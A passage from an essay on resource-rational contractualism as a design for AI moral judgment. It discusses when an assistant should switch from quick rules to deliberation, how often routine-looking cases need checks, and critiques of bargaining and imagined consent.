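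Psychologists also disagree about how well this account describes people. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise the dual-process theory on which the 2023 model draws. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use. Even if people lack a switch between processes, one could still work in a machine, but its designers would have less reason to copy people.

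### Recognising an unreliable judgment

To decide whether deliberation is worth the resources it uses, a system has to estimate beforehand how much it would improve the answer. Finding the best policy for making this decision is often computationally intractable. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) describes the hypothesis that the brain approximates such a policy through reinforcement learning. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) found that people learn to plan more when planning takes few resources, but that learning too quickly from each experience may mislead some of them.

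The switch is therefore another learned judge, and the system needs it only because limited computing prevents it from always deliberating. When the switch wrongly chooses a quick judgment, the error remains because the deliberation that would have corrected it never runs.

These errors are likely to occur in the same cases as the quick judgment's errors. In the experiment with four prompts, the same language model judged how unusual the case was, how high the stakes were and what to do. Without information about the owner's mother, a request to clear out some old paper looks ordinary and unimportant, and the same missing information makes the quick verdict wrong.

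Levine and colleagues suggest training the switch with a reward for accuracy and efficiency. Such a system gets feedback only on the method it used, so if it always picks the rule, it never learns that a negotiation would have done better. It needs to deliberate occasionally on cases that look routine, for the same reason that AlphaZero needs to explore moves its network ranks low.

Those checks would have to be fairly frequent. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests, and its rules would give the wrong answer to 100 of them. The switch sends 100 requests to deliberation, but only 40 of these are ones the rules would get wrong, which leaves 60 errors among the 9,900 requests that seemed routine. If the system also deliberates on a random 1% of those 9,900, it has about a 55% chance of finding none of the errors. If it deliberates on 5% of them, that chance falls to about 5%. Both figures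 assume that deliberation gives the right answer.

The assistant could also learn about its mistakes from outcomes, but Maier and colleagues expect learning to work best where feedback is frequent, prompt and accurate. The owner may not look for the letters for years. For such cases, designers could write part of the switch by hand and require the assistant to deliberate or ask before doing anything irreversible. The assistant would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible, but that is usually easier than knowing what someone treasures.

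### Who takes part, and does imagined consent count?

Even a perfect switch between quick judgment and deliberation would only bring the system closer to the ideal negotiation, and that ideal has critics. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the psychological theory has trouble explaining people's moral judgments about animals and future generations, who cannot bargain. Levine, Chater and colleagues allow that people's interests include concern for others, so a bargainer who cares about an animal could protect it. But the animal's protection would then depend on who is bargaining, which matters more for an AI system's ideal than for a theory of how people think.

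People may bargain from very unequal positions. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree, but without a deal one gets $4 elsewhere and the other gets nothing. The Nash solution gives each person $3 more than they would get without a deal, so the first gets $7 and the second, who had no alternative, gets $3. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that explaining moral judgments in unequal situations requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

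Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that some people have almost no bargaining power and that many of us still think they are owed basic rights. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), their response to 27 commentaries, they treat the criticism as an opportunity to revise the theory and clarify its limits. Gabriel and Franklin, who also helped write the AI proposal, concede more to the critics in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* They suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. That could remove the advantage of having better alternatives, but designers would have to specify what impartial people would consider, which is harder to write down than a product of gains.

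Sometimes no agreement would benefit everyone. If one household wants to cut down a shared tree for light, the other wants to keep it for shade, and neither would accept compensation, the tree stays. This outcome depends on what the designers assume happens without an agreement. Here they assume things stay as they are, which favours the household that wants to keep the tree. When a situation is new, involves many parties and needs a definite settlement, Levine and colleagues recommend real bargaining, such as in legislatures and citizens' assemblies. But these bodies often settle disputes by voting, which can leave some people with a result they reject, as can the procedures that select statements from people's stated opinions.

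The AI proposal also allows for other ideals, such as maximising total benefit or following principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise a similar point as an objection in *What is Morality for?*, arguing that other moral theories can be combined with limited resources in the same way. Trading effort against accuracy therefore gives designers no reason to prefer contractualism, so they need a separate argument for it. The choice of ideal can change the answer, as the ten tokens show.

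A further objection is that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The neighbours in the New Year's example consented to the party, whereas Chloe's consent existed only in a language model's reasoning. If she complains that nobody asked her, one could reply that she would have said yes, but that is evidence about her interests, not permission. The reply is even weaker when the system imagining her consent works for someone who benefits from it. For foreseeable emergencies, people could give real consent in advance. The two households could agree on when either one's assistant may enter the other's house. The assistant would still have to recognise a burst pipe, but it would not have to guess what the neighbour would allow.
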